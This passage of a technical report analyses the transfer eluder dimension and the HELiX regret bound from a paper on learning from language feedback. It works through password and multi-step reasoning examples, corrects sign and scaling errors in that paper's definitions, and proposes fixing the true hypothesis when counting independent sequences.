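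The clause about larger scales can't be dropped, because the regret proof depends on it here as it does for visible rewards. The main point of the example still holds after the correction. For a 20-bit password, the dimension is 20 instead of 1, still far below the 1,048,575 for a learner that gets only the reward.

### The same messages with other verifiers

The value L comes from the way this particular verifier grades errors. Four verifiers can read exactly the same feedback and produce four different dimensions, as a direct count shows for scales below 1:

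| When the verifier returns a positive loss | Dimension for L = 4 | Dimension in general |
|---|---|---|
| Any bit of the feedback is inconsistent (loss 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Any bit is inconsistent (loss equal to the fraction of such bits) | 4 | L |
| The hypothesis is wrong about whether the whole string is correct (loss 1) | 15 | 2^L − 1 |
| A bit in the first half is inconsistent (loss 1) | infinite | infinite |

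All four make the feedback unbiased, because the true password always has loss 0.

The all-or-nothing verifier gives every wrong password an excess of 1 after any action. This exceeds the limit at every scale below 1, so the value under the full definition is again 1. The verifier that checks only the whole string discards everything except the reward, so the learner again has to try passwords one by one.

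The verifier that ignores the second half of the message is even worse for the learner. Two passwords with the same first half have the same loss on every action and every feedback, but different rewards, so the learner can try one of them forever without telling the two apart. With L = 4, it soon finds the first two bits but can never narrow down the four remaining candidates. Every message contains the missing information, but if the learner can read the feedback only through this verifier, its regret over T rounds is at least 3T/4, averaged over those four passwords.

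The scale of the loss also affects the dimension. If the learner sees an action's reward exactly and the verifier returns a tenth of the squared error, the learner can rule out the same hypotheses as it could with the full squared error. But a reward difference of just over ε between two hypotheses now adds only a little over ε²/10 per play, so the same action can appear ten times in an independent sequence instead of once. A separate condition, discriminative feedback, specifies how large the excess must be relative to the reward difference.

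The transfer eluder dimension therefore depends on both the environment and the verifier. Xu and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to judge whether feedback is consistent with a hypothesis. A model that interprets the feedback more precisely could lower the dimension, even if the feedback itself stays the same.

### A number that the learner never computes

Calculating the dimension requires knowing the expected verifier loss under the feedback of every hypothesis in H. The learner doesn't know the feedback mapping, so it couldn't calculate the dimension even with unlimited computing power.

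Xu and colleagues describe the transfer eluder dimension as a tool for analysis and say that their algorithms run without its value. HELiX, their optimistic algorithm for this setting, needs the reward mapping, the verifier's losses and a set of thresholds for discarding hypotheses. The dimension appears only in the bound on its regret. They also say that there is no way to estimate the dimension directly when language models carry out the algorithm. In the password example, a few lines of counting are enough to work it out, because the feedback follows an exact rule. When a human critic gives feedback and a language model interprets her comments, nobody can write down the feedback distributions, so the size of the regret bound is unknown even if all the assumptions hold.

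## One reasoning problem under four kinds of feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* compares four kinds of feedback on a single task. A learner has to find a hidden solution, the one correct sequence of L reasoning steps. Each step comes from a set S of n possible steps. The reward is 1 if all L steps are correct and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis specifies one sequence as the solution and the rules for criticising the others.

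After each attempt, the learner receives one of the following:

- the reward only, that is, whether the whole solution is correct;
- the index of the first wrong step;
- a correction, which gives the index of the first wrong step and the right step for that position;
- a demonstration of the whole solution.

Xu and colleagues give the transfer eluder dimension for the four kinds of feedback as O(n^L), O(nL), O(L) and O(1), where O(·) means "at most of the order of". The example is meant to show that the dimension falls as the feedback becomes more helpful. The figures describe a sensible learner's progress well, but two of them don't follow from the definition of the dimension.

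### How a learner finds the solution

Suppose the solution is a sequence of five steps, each a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 100,000 candidates. Let the hidden solution be 20714. An optimist can play any candidate that fits the feedback so far, since each would earn a reward of 1 if it were the solution. Suppose it always plays the smallest such number.

With the reward only, it starts at 00000 and counts upwards, so it makes 20,714 wrong attempts.

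When the feedback is the index of the first wrong step, the learner plays 00000 and finds out that step 1 is wrong. This rules out every solution that starts with 0. It plays 10000 with the same result, and then 20000, where the first wrong step is step 3. It now knows that the solution starts with 20, and tries 20100, 20200 and so on until the index moves past step 3. The learner still searches by brute force, but one position at a time, and makes 14 wrong attempts in all.

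With corrections, the learner doesn't need that search. After it plays 00000, it is told that step 1 should be 2. It then plays 20000 and is told that step 3 should be 7. It plays 20700 and 20710 before reaching 20714, so it makes four wrong attempts in total. With a demonstration, it makes only one.

| Feedback | Dimension according to Xu and colleagues | Wrong attempts for 20714 | Most wrong attempts for any solution |
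|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | O(n^L) | 20,714 | 99,999 |
| Index of the first wrong step | O(nL) | 14 | 45 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | O(L) | 4 | 5 |
| Demonstration | O(1) | 1 | 1 |

The worst case with index feedback is 45 because the learner can try at most nine wrong steps at each of the five positions. With corrections, it can fail only once at each position, however many steps it can choose from. If there were 1,000 possible steps instead of ten, the worst cases for the four kinds of feedback would be about 10^15, 4,995, 5 and 1.

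No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer wrong attempts. An opponent giving index feedback can put off choosing a solution for as long as possible. At the first position where more than one step is still possible, the opponent declares the learner's step wrong. Each attempt then rules out at most one step at one position, so the learner needs 45 wrong attempts before only one solution is left. The same tactic forces 99,999 wrong attempts with only the reward, five with corrections and one with a demonstration.

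*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a similar lower bound for visible rewards. If one of A actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 1/2, regret is at least proportional to the smaller of A and T.

### Counting with any pair of hypotheses

The transfer eluder dimension, as defined, is much larger than O(nL) for index feedback and much larger than O(L) for corrections. The following count, worked out for this report, shows why.

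Suppose we list the 10,000 solutions that end in 0, in any order. For each one, we compare two hypotheses: that it is the right solution, and that the right solution has the same first four steps but ends in 1. For example, the hypothesis that 31570 is right and the hypothesis that 31571 is right differ by 1 on the reward of 31570.

Both hypotheses also predict the same feedback on every other solution in the list, because each of those differs from 3157 in the first four steps. If the learner played 31240 earlier, both imply that the first wrong step was step 3 and that it should have been 5. Past feedback therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses, whether it gives indices or corrections, and 31570 is transfer independent of all the earlier actions at any scale below 1.

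The same argument works for every solution in the list, so the dimension is at least 10,000 for both kinds of feedback, and at least n^(L−1) in general.

A better verifier can't reduce this number, because hypotheses that generate the same feedback have zero excess loss on each other's feedback whenever it is unbiased.

For index feedback, the dimension is larger still. We can compare each of the 90,000 solutions that end in a step from 1 to 9 with the solution that has the same first four steps but ends in 0. Even an earlier action with the same first four steps doesn't separate these two hypotheses, because its first wrong step is step 5 under both.

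With the all-or-nothing verifier, which returns 1 for any mismatch, the exact value is 90,000, because only nine of any ten solutions that share their first four steps can appear in the sequence. After nine have failed at step 5, the tenth is the only hypothesis that fits, so its reward is certain. With corrections, the exact value is 10,000, because a single failure at step 5 reveals the right last step.

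By this count, finding out where the first mistake is reduces the dimension only from 99,999 to 90,000, but it reduces the worst-case number of wrong attempts from 99,999 to 45.

The gap arises because the definition includes disagreements that the learner never has to resolve. If the solution is 20714 and the learner plays 31240, the feedback is that step 1 is wrong. This rules out both 31570 and 31571, so it no longer matters which of them would have been the better guess. The definition still counts this pair because it allows either hypothesis to be true. It lets each action in the sequence come with a different true hypothesis, even though the true hypothesis stays the same from round to round.

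### Keeping the true hypothesis fixed

The remedy is to choose one true hypothesis η∗ for the whole sequence and require every pair to contain it. An action a is then independent of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ at scale ε if some hypothesis η in H satisfies

Σᵢ ( E_η∗[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − m_η∗(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε² and |r_η(a) − r∗(a)| > ε.

The feedback always comes from η∗, and the rest of the definition stays the same. We call the resulting count the dimension at the true hypothesis. It can't exceed the transfer eluder dimension, because its definition allows fewer pairs.

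In the reasoning problem, η∗ and a rival hypothesis disagree about the reward of only two actions, the true solution and the rival's solution. Playing the true solution rules out every rival, so it can appear only at the end of a sequence, and only if some rival still fits the feedback. That rival's solution could take the true solution's place without changing the length. To find the longest sequence, we therefore need to consider only wrong solutions, each of which fits the feedback on all the earlier ones.

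Such a sequence is a possible run of an optimistic learner, so its greatest length is the worst-case number of wrong attempts. With the all-or-nothing verifier, the values at any scale below 1 are:

| Feedback | Any pair allowed | Every pair contains η∗ | Values for n = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | n^L − 1 | n^L − 1 | 99,999 and 99,999 |
| Index of the first wrong step | (n − 1) n^(L−1) | (n − 1)L | 90,000 and 45 |
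| Correction of the first wrong step | n^(L−1) | L | 10,000 and 5 |
| Demonstration | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

With η∗ fixed, the values have the orders that Xu and colleagues report. Their proof for index feedback in effect fixes η∗ too. They start from the rules of η∗, group the wrong solutions by the position of their first error, and show that two solutions in a group can't both appear if they have the same wrong step at that position. This gives an upper bound of nL + 1, or 51 in the example. The bound is slightly too high because it counts all n steps at each position as wrong, although one is right, and adds one for the true solution.

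Their proof for corrections has a different problem. It shows that the position of the first error must keep moving forward, and concludes that the sequence has at most L actions "for any pair" of hypotheses. That argument uses the same pair throughout, but the definition lets the pair change with each action. If the definition required a single pair for the whole sequence, the dimension would be 1 for all four kinds of feedback, because the two hypotheses would disagree only about the rewards of their own two solutions, and playing either solution would show which hypothesis was wrong. To get L, the true hypothesis has to stay fixed while the other one changes.

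This has precedents in work on visible rewards. Li and colleagues and *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) fix one function in every pair. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* does the same and then takes the largest value over all choices of that function.

Taking the largest value over η∗ would also work for hidden rewards, and the result doesn't require knowing the true η∗. This doesn't change the value in the reasoning problem, because relabelling the steps at each position turns any solution into any other. It also doesn't weaken the regret guarantee, because the proof only uses pairs that contain η∗.

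### The verifiers in the appendix

Fixing η∗ does not remove every difficulty, because the verifiers Xu and colleagues use are not all-or-nothing. Two of them also have the wrong sign in the appendix.

For corrections, the printed loss is the number of steps on which a hypothesis agrees with the feedback, divided by L. For demonstrations, it is 1 if the hypothesis names the demonstrated solution and 0 otherwise. Both formulas are reversed, because a verifier loss should penalise disagreement. As printed, the demonstration verifier gives the true solution a loss of 1 and every other solution a loss of 0, which violates the assumption of unbiased feedback. In the proofs, a small loss means agreement, so the intended meaning is clear, and replacing "equal" with "not equal" in both formulas fixes the error. The verifiers suggested in the appendix for learning from preferences and for imitating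 an expert have the same error.

The size of the losses also matters. For index feedback, the printed loss is the squared difference between the reported index and the index a hypothesis predicts, divided by L². Suppose a fully correct solution has index L + 1, which is 6 here. If the truth is 20714 and the learner plays 20713, the reported index is 5. The hypothesis 20713 predicts 6, so its loss is only 1/25.

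At scale 0.98, the limit on the past losses is just over 0.96, so the hypothesis 20713 still counts as fitting after 24 such losses. The action 20713 can therefore appear 25 times in an independent sequence, as can each of the other eight solutions that are wrong only in the last step. The dimension at the true hypothesis is then at least 9 × 25 = 225, instead of 45.

It can't exceed 1,125, however. Every mismatch adds at least 1/25 to the total, so at any scale below 1, each action's rival can mismatch at most 24 earlier entries. So we can divide the sequence into 25 lists by putting each action in a list where its rival has no mismatch. Each list is then an independent sequence for the all-or-nothing verifier and has at most 45 entries, and 25 × 45 = 1,125.

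For corrections, after the sign is fixed, a mismatch has a loss of at least 1/5. The learner can repeat one wrong solution five times at each of the five positions, and the same division into lists shows that no sequence is longer, so the dimension at the true hypothesis is 25 instead of 5.

Xu and colleagues state their values for ε below 1/(2L), where these graded losses cause no problem. But the definition takes the largest count over ε and all coarser scales, which is also why the value in the bitwise password example rose from 1 to L. The full definition gives 45 and 5 only if η∗ is fixed and the verifier is all-or-nothing. With the graded verifiers, a fixed η∗ still keeps the dimension from growing exponentially with L.

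The 2026 conference version does not correct the table of orders, and other work has begun to apply the transfer eluder dimension to similar problems. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains language models on reasoning tasks with both numerical rewards and written critiques, uses the dimension to argue that critiques can reduce the number of samples exponentially. If a critique only locates or corrects the first error, such an argument must use the dimension at the true hypothesis, because the dimension as originally defined is still exponential in L.

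## What a finite dimension requires of the feedback

The definition of the transfer eluder dimension does not tie the feedback on an action to that action's own reward. Xu and colleagues call feedback *discriminative* when this tie exists. They prove that, for problems with such feedback, the dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension after rescaling the verifier loss. The dimension is infinite without the tie.

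### Discriminative feedback

The feedback that a hypothesis η generates is discriminative if some constant C_F > 0 satisfies, for every action a and every hypothesis η′ in H,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C_F × ( E_η[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − m_η(a) ).

The left side is the squared error that η′ makes about the reward of a when η is true. The bracket is the excess verifier loss of η′ on the same action. So a hypothesis that is badly wrong about an action's reward must also fit the feedback on that action poorly. If C_F has to be large, large errors about the reward produce only a small excess loss.

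In the password problem with feedback on every bit, if two candidate passwords differ in one bit, the rewards they imply for guessing either one differ by 1. The wrong candidate has an excess of only 1/L, so the smallest constant that works is L. For demonstrations in the reasoning problem, the smallest constant is 1. Only one solution is correct, so the learner can work out its reward by comparing its attempt with the demonstration, even though the demonstration doesn't refer to that attempt. No constant works when a critic answers an action with "thanks" whether she liked it or not, because the hypotheses that she liked it and that she didn't imply different rewards, but the excess is 0.

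### No harder than learning from reward

Let R be the set of reward functions r_η for all η in H, and let C_F ℓ be the verifier loss multiplied by C_F. Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues reads

dim_TE(H, C_F ℓ, ε) ≤ dim(R, ε).

For the proof, suppose that the condition holds for every pair of hypotheses. Take any sequence that the left side counts, with its scale ε′ ≥ ε. For each action aₖ in it, some pair η, η′ has a total scaled excess of at most ε′² on the earlier actions but differs by more than ε′ on the reward of aₖ. By the condition,

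Σᵢ (r_η(aᵢ) − r_η′(aᵢ))² ≤ Σᵢ C_F × ( E_η[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η′)] − m_η(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε′², where the sums run over the actions aᵢ before aₖ.

The two reward functions therefore nearly agree on the earlier actions but differ on aₖ, so aₖ is also ε′-independent in the ordinary sense. This holds for every action in the sequence, so the eluder dimension is at least the sequence's length.

Xu and colleagues conclude that discriminative problems are "no harder than their reward-only counterparts". That is true of the scaled loss, but their regret bound uses the unscaled loss that the verifier returns.

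### What the scaling hides

The scaling can matter a lot when the feedback gives the index of the first wrong step. With the graded verifier, a hypothesis that is wrong about the reward of an attempt with L steps has an excess of at least 1/L², and the excess equals 1/L² when only the last step is wrong. The smallest constant is therefore L², or 25 for five steps.

Multiplying the loss by 25 makes every mismatch cost at least 1, which has the same effect as the all-or-nothing verifier. Without the scaling, a pair that disagrees about an attempt may gain only 1/25 each time the learner repeats it, so each of the 90,000 attempts in the longest sequence can appear 25 times. The same count for the other kinds of feedback, worked out for this report with ten possible steps, five positions and the signs in the printed losses corrected, gives the following values at any scale below 1:

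| Feedback | Smallest C_F | Dimension with the loss scaled by C_F | Dimension with the loss as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 99,999 | 99,999 |
| Index of the first wrong step | 25 | 90,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Demonstration | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the unscaled loss, the dimension makes the problem look more than 22 times harder under index feedback, which tells the learner where its first mistake is, than under reward alone, which tells it only whether the solution is right. This is wrong, since the learner needs at most 45 wrong attempts with index feedback. Part of the error comes from letting the pairs vary freely. At the true hypothesis, the dimension is at most 1,125 for index feedback even without scaling, compared with 99,999 for reward alone.

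A version of Proposition 1 without scaling does hold, with the constant on the other side:

dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) ≤ ⌈C_F⌉ × dim(R, ε),

where ⌈C_F⌉ is C_F rounded up to a whole number. To see this, go through an independent sequence in order and distribute its actions over ⌈C_F⌉ lists. The pair that makes an action independent has a total squared reward difference of at most C_F ε′² on all the earlier actions. On at least one list, its share is therefore at most ε′², and the action can join that list. Each list is then an independent sequence in the ordinary sense, so none is longer than dim(R, ε).

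In the reasoning problem, the factor of 25 is an artefact, because the feedback is exact and the learner can discard a hypothesis after a single positive loss, however small. With noisy feedback, the factor can reflect a real difficulty. Suppose that in one round out of 100, at random, the critic who answers action a with "thanks" also says truthfully whether a is good. Action a is worth 1 or 0, and the alternative, b, is worth 0.5. The wrong hypothesis now has an excess of 0.01 on a, so C_F is 100. The scaled dimension is 1, the same as the eluder dimension, and Proposition 1 suggests that the learner is no worse off than if it saw the reward.

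But if a is worthless, an optimistic learner plays it 100 times on average before the critic's feedback shows this, and loses 50. A learner that saw the reward would play it once and lose 0.5. The unscaled dimension is 100, which describes the optimistic learner's situation much better.

### A condition at the truth, a proof for every pair

The proposition also doesn't match its proof. Xu and colleagues call a problem discriminative if the condition holds when η is the true hypothesis η∗, but the proof applies the condition to whichever pair makes an action independent, and that pair need not contain η∗.

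The coin from the opening example is a counterexample to the stated version. Let the coin be either fair or unable to land heads, and let the strict verifier reject only impossible feedback. Suppose the coin is fair. Whichever side the learner calls, the hypothesis that heads never comes up has an excess of 0.5 and is wrong about the reward by 0.5. The condition holds at the truth with C_F = 0.5, so the problem counts as discriminative. There are only two reward functions, so the eluder dimension is 1 at any scale below 0.5.

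The transfer eluder dimension also covers the case in which the coin never lands heads. The fair-coin hypothesis then always has an excess of 0, which is still 0 after multiplying by C_F, so the dimension is infinite.

It seems better to keep the condition at η∗ and restrict both dimensions to pairs that contain η∗ than to require the condition for every η in H. Either change makes the proof correct as printed, but the second would require good feedback under false hypotheses too. With the restriction, the proposition compares the dimension at the true hypothesis with an eluder dimension in which every pair contains r∗, and both are 1 with a fair coin.

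*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* bounds this restricted eluder dimension for linear functions. The bound holds for any true function, and it grows linearly with the number of weights and only logarithmically with 1/ε. A discriminative problem with linear rewards therefore has a small dimension at the true hypothesis as long as C_F is moderate.

### When the learner can calculate the reward from the feedback

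The main example of discriminative feedback that Xu and colleagues give is one where the reward is the average of a known function of the feedback. Let g(a, o) be a number between 0 and 1 that the learner can calculate from an action and the comment on it, and let r_η(a) = E_η[g(a, O)]. The verifier returns the squared error

ℓ(a, o, η′) = (g(a, o) − r_η′(a))².

This is the noisy score from the discussion of squared losses, with g(a, O) as the score. The expected loss of η′ is again the variance of the score plus the squared reward difference, because the cross term averages to 0 when r_η(a) is the mean of g. The excess therefore equals the squared reward difference, so the condition holds with equality for every pair with C_F = 1.

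The appendix by Xu and colleagues shows only that the squared reward difference is at most the *raw* expected loss of η′, whereas the definition requires a bound by the excess loss. The raw bound is not enough, because it also holds for a verifier that always returns 1, which gives the learner no information. Subtracting the noise from the raw loss completes the argument.

With this verifier the two dimensions coincide, and the learner is effectively seeing a noisy reward. Suppose a film critic writes "two stars out of five, the ending is rushed", and g converts the stars to 0.4. The verifier compares 0.4 with the reward that each hypothesis predicts. It does not use the remark about the ending, even though that remark might also apply to other films. The squared loss improves the regret bound's dependence on the number of rounds T to order √T, but that is also the usual rate when the reward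 is visible. Language therefore has no advantage over numbers in this example, which is the cleanest one of discriminative feedback.

### Repeating one action

Proposition 1 shows that discriminative feedback is sufficient for a finite dimension when there are finitely many actions. The following converse, worked out for this report, shows that it is also necessary.

Suppose that the transfer eluder dimension at scale ε is a finite number d. Then, for every action a and every pair η, η′ whose rewards on a differ by more than ε,

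|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ d × ( E_η[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − m_η(a) ).

The proof is by contradiction and uses repeated plays of a. Let D be the reward difference and x the excess, and suppose that the inequality fails, so that dx < D². Then ε and √(dx) are both smaller than D, so we can choose a scale ε′ < D that is at least as large as both. Consider the sequence in which a appears d + 1 times. Before each play, the pair's total excess over the earlier plays is at most dx ≤ ε′², but its reward difference at a is D > ε′. Each play is therefore independent of the earlier ones, so the sequence is an independent sequence of length d + 1. This contradicts the assumption that no independent sequence is longer than d.

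This is the discriminative condition with C_F = d, for all reward differences above ε. If the hypotheses' rewards never differ by a smaller positive amount, it is the full condition. The argument relies on choosing a scale larger than ε, which the definition allows. If the definition used only the scale ε, the same sequence would show only that the excess is above ε²/d, however large the reward difference.

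The infinite dimension of random text also depends on letting an action appear more than once. Xu and colleagues must allow repeats, even though they write the earlier actions as a set, because they assume a finite set of actions and still give random text an infinite dimension. Without repeats, no sequence could be longer than the number of actions. A regret bound also has to allow for repeats, since a learner may return to the same action many times.

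The dimension is bounded from the other side too. Suppose the condition holds with a constant C for all reward differences above ε, and take an independent sequence at scale ε′ ≥ ε. A pair that makes a independent differs by more than ε′ on its reward, so each earlier play of a has added more than ε′²/C to the pair's total. The limit is ε′², so there were fewer than C earlier plays, and a appears at most ⌈C⌉ times in all. With |A| actions, the sequence has at most |A| × ⌈C⌉ entries. Taking C to be the smallest constant that works, we get

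C ≤ dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) ≤ |A| × ⌈C⌉.

For a finite set of actions, the transfer eluder dimension is finite exactly when the feedback on each action reveals that action's own reward to within ε. The learner could then recover any action's reward by playing that action often enough, but this may take a great many plays. For example, with d = 5 and ε = 0.1, two hypotheses that differ by just over 0.1 may have average losses that differ by only 0.002 per play, and detecting that difference could take hundreds of thousands of plays if the losses are noisy.

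This requirement still applies when the true hypothesis η∗ is fixed. The sequence in the proof uses the same pair throughout, so one can choose a pair that contains η∗. A finite dimension at η∗ then implies the condition at η∗, which is how Xu and colleagues define a discriminative problem.

### Problems that the setting admits and the bound excludes

Xu and colleagues stress that LLF problems need not be discriminative. They present this as the main difference from interaction-grounded learning, where the learner can decode the reward from the feedback. They write that when non-discriminative feedback reveals something about the best action, "LLF reflects a reduced learning complexity".

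This is right about the setting. Their three assumptions allow feedback that gives no information about the reward of the action it responds to, and some learners can do well with it. But the transfer eluder dimension doesn't reflect the reduced complexity. By the converse, it is infinite in all such problems, so the regret bound guarantees nothing, unless the missing information concerns only reward differences of at most ε. That exception helps little, because ε in their regret bound can be as small as 1/T², which is one millionth for 1,000 rounds.

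This happens easily in problems with several objectives. Suppose a travel site reports that a hotel scores 0.9 for cleanliness and 0.2 for location, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. If the traveller's weights are known, the report determines the reward. If they aren't, the reward could be 0.55 for someone who cares equally about both, or 0.2 for someone who cares only about location, and repeating the report won't settle which. Xu and colleagues classify learning from such reward vectors as discriminative in their comparison of learning frameworks, but in the text they distinguish it from discriminative LLF because the vector may not determine the reward. By the converse, the first classification is correct only if the vector, as the verifier uses it, determines the reward.

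### Information about other actions

In every problem with a finite dimension, the feedback on an action reveals that action's reward. Observing the reward directly gives the same information, so any advantage of language feedback over reward must come from what the feedback on one action reveals about the rewards of other actions.

The all-or-nothing verifier and the one that checks only the whole string separate these effects in the password problem. Both have C_F = 1, so they reveal the reward of the string just played equally well. For a 20-bit password, however, the dimension is 1 with the first verifier and 1,048,575 with the second. With the first, feedback on a single string determines the reward of every other string, while the second usually rules out only the string that the learner tried. In the inequality above, the dimension equals the lower limit C in the first case and is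 one below the upper limit |A| × ⌈C⌉ in the second.

We therefore can't infer much from a constant C_F about how much a learner gains from language. *Critique-GRPO* adopts the discriminative condition, which it calls "reward-informative feedback", and the bound by the eluder dimension. That bound can show that critiques do no harm, apart from the scaling, but not that they help, because the same bound holds for a critique that only repeats the reward. The exponential saving that *Critique-GRPO* claims has to be derived from a separate count of how many other answers each critique rules out.

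A complaint about an unmet requirement can give the learner information about actions other than the one it played. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that never sees its numerical utility and receives comments that may reveal which of a user's hard requirements an action violates. If someone rejects a flat because it doesn't allow pets, the learner can also rule out every other flat that doesn't allow them, which it couldn't do from a score of 0 alone.

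Such comments needn't reveal how much the user likes the flats that meet all the requirements. If two hypotheses agree on the requirements but assign one of those flats utilities that differ by more than ε, and the comments are the same under both, the transfer eluder dimension at scale ε is infinite. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best action. Once the learner has reached a region where every action meets the requirements, the remaining regret depends on how much the utility varies among the acceptable actions.

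## The regret guarantee and its proof

A small transfer eluder dimension is only useful if some learner can exploit it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* presents such a learner, HELiX (short for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration"), and bounds its regret in terms of the dimension. The proof closely follows the one for noisy, visible rewards, with verifier losses in place of squared errors. The bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T, and a small example below shows that no learner can avoid this worse rate in general.

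### How HELiX chooses an action

HELiX starts with the set of hypotheses, the reward that each one implies for each action, and the verifier. It plays its first action at random. After t rounds, it adds up the verifier's losses for each hypothesis η over all the feedback so far, which gives a cumulative loss L_t(η). It then takes these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose cumulative loss is more than β_t above the lowest one. The threshold β_t allows for noise. Discarded hypotheses never return.
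2. Check whether some action is optimal under every remaining hypothesis. If so, play it.
3. Otherwise, play the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis allows.

For step 2, HELiX computes

min_π max_η ( maxₐ r_η(a) − r_η(π) ),

where π can be a single action or a random choice among several, and η runs over the remaining hypotheses. The result is 0 exactly when they agree on an optimal action. Since the set of hypotheses only shrinks, they still agree in all later rounds. The coin with three possible biases shows how quickly this can happen. Calling tails is optimal under all three hypotheses, so HELiX calls tails from the second round on without having ruled anything out. The step matters most when the feedback names the best action but says nothing about its reward.

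The guarantee is stated in rounds and does not limit computing time. With a trillion hypotheses, even the first step would take too much computation, so the version built from language models samples a few hypotheses instead.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues states that, under their three assumptions, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε_T),

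up to factors that are logarithmic in T.

N is a *covering number*, which measures how many meaningfully different hypotheses H contains. The distance between two hypotheses is the largest difference between their verifier losses on any action and feedback. The covering number at scale α is the smallest number of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in H lies within α of one of them. For a finite H, it is at most |H|. In the coin problem with the strict verifier, the biases 0.1 and 0.5 have the same loss on every call and reply, so the three hypotheses have a covering number of 2. An infinite H can also have a finite covering number. For linear rewards with d unknown weights, Russo and Van Roy show that log N is of order d log(1/α).

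The scale ε_T is the larger of 1/T² and the smallest error that any false hypothesis makes about the reward of any action. The theorem also uses ε_T as the scale for the covering number N. This seems to be a mistake, because the last line of the proof needs a scale of at most 1/T². Using 1/T² for N fixes it.

### From regret to width

As long as η∗ is in the version space, the regret of an optimistic round is at most the width at the chosen action, as with visible rewards, but the width is now taken over the hypotheses in the version space. A round in which HELiX plays a consensus action adds no regret, because that action is also optimal under η∗.

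Let p be the probability that HELiX ever discards η∗. If it does, the regret is at most T, so this case adds at most pT to the expected regret. The proof sets the thresholds so that p is at most 1/T, which limits the added regret to at most 1. The rest of the proof bounds the sum of the widths.

### What a surviving hypothesis can hide

Let X(η) be the total excess verifier loss of η on the actions played so far, when the feedback comes from η∗. HELiX can't calculate X(η), but the observed difference L_t(η) − L_t(η∗) estimates it, because η∗ has the lowest expected loss on every action when feedback is unbiased.

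If η is still in the version space, its cumulative loss is at most β_t above the lowest one, and therefore at most β_t above that of η∗. If β_t is also large enough to bound the estimate's error, then X(η) is at most 2β_t. Xu and colleagues get 3β_t because they count the threshold twice, and the constants below follow theirs.

Fix ε and let β be the final and largest threshold, β_T. An optimistic round is *wide* if the width at its action is above ε. In a wide round, some surviving η differs from η∗ by more than ε on the reward of the chosen action. If that action is ε-transfer dependent on a list of earlier actions, η has an excess of more than ε² on the list, since otherwise, by the definition of dependence, η and η∗ would differ by at most ε on that reward. If the action depends on each of K lists with no rounds in common, X(η) is more than Kε². Since X(η) is at most 3β, K is less than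 3β/ε².

### Counting the wide rounds

Let K be 3β/ε² rounded up, and start with K empty lists. Go through the wide rounds in order, and add each action to a list on which it does not depend. There is always such a list, because an action in a wide round can't depend on all K of them. Every list then forms an independent sequence, so none has more than dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) entries. The number of wide rounds is therefore at most

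(3β/ε² + 1) × dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε).

This is a pigeonhole argument, and it comes from the proof by Russo and Van Roy for visible rewards.

To turn the count into a sum, write d for the dimension at scale ε_T and sort the widths from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest width is above ε, there are at least k wide rounds, so k ≤ (3β/ε² + 1)d. For k > d, this means that the k-th largest width is at most √(3βd/(k − d)), or below ε_T. (This step relies on the dimension never rising as ε grows.) The d largest widths add up to at most d, and the sum of 1/√j for j from 1 to T is at most 2√T. With ε_T = 1/T², the widths below ε_T add up to at most 1/T. Altogether,

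Regret(T) ≤ 1 + 1/T + d + 2√(3dβT).

### Setting the threshold

The remaining step is to choose β. In each round, the difference between the losses of η and η∗ lies between −1 and 1. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the sum of these differences over T rounds differs from its expected value by more than √(2T log(2/q)) with probability at most q.

This has to hold for all hypotheses at once, because the noise itself decides which wrong hypotheses survive. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the failure probability p among the N hypotheses of the cover and among all rounds, and get

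β_T = √(2T log(10NT²/(3p))) + 2αT.

The last term accounts for the distance between a hypothesis and the nearest one in the cover, and is negligible when α = 1/T². N depends only on the verifier, so setting HELiX's thresholds doesn't require knowledge of how the environment generates feedback.

Since β is of order √T, the term √(dβT) is of order T^(3/4). With visible rewards, β is only of order log |F|, as in the proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, so the same term is of order √T.

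### A smaller dimension is enough

The proof applies the definition of dependence only to pairs consisting of η∗, which generates the feedback, and a hypothesis that HELiX hasn't discarded. The whole argument, including the lists, therefore still holds with the dimension at the true hypothesis in place of dim_TE.

This can improve the bound. In the five-step reasoning problem with index feedback and an all-or-nothing verifier, the dimension falls from 90,000 to 45. The leading term contains the square root of the dimension, so it shrinks by a factor of about 45.

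### A problem that costs T^(3/4)

Xu and colleagues describe the slower rate as "a principled consequence of our minimal assumptions", but they don't prove that a faster rate is impossible. The following example, worked out for this report, suggests they are right.

There are two actions, a and b. Under η₁, action a has reward 1/2 + D/2 and action b has reward 1/2 − D/2, for some small D. Under η₂, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action the learner plays, its feedback is a coin toss that lands heads with probability 1/2 + D²/2 under η₁ and 1/2 − D²/2 under η₂. The verifier gives η₁ a loss of 1 for tails and 0 for heads, and gives η₂ a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

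Whichever hypothesis is true, the other has an excess of D² per round and is off by D on both rewards, so the feedback is discriminative with C_F = 1. The transfer eluder dimension is 1 at any scale below D, because a second action could be independent only at a scale ε′ with both D² ≤ ε′² and D > ε′, and no such scale exists.

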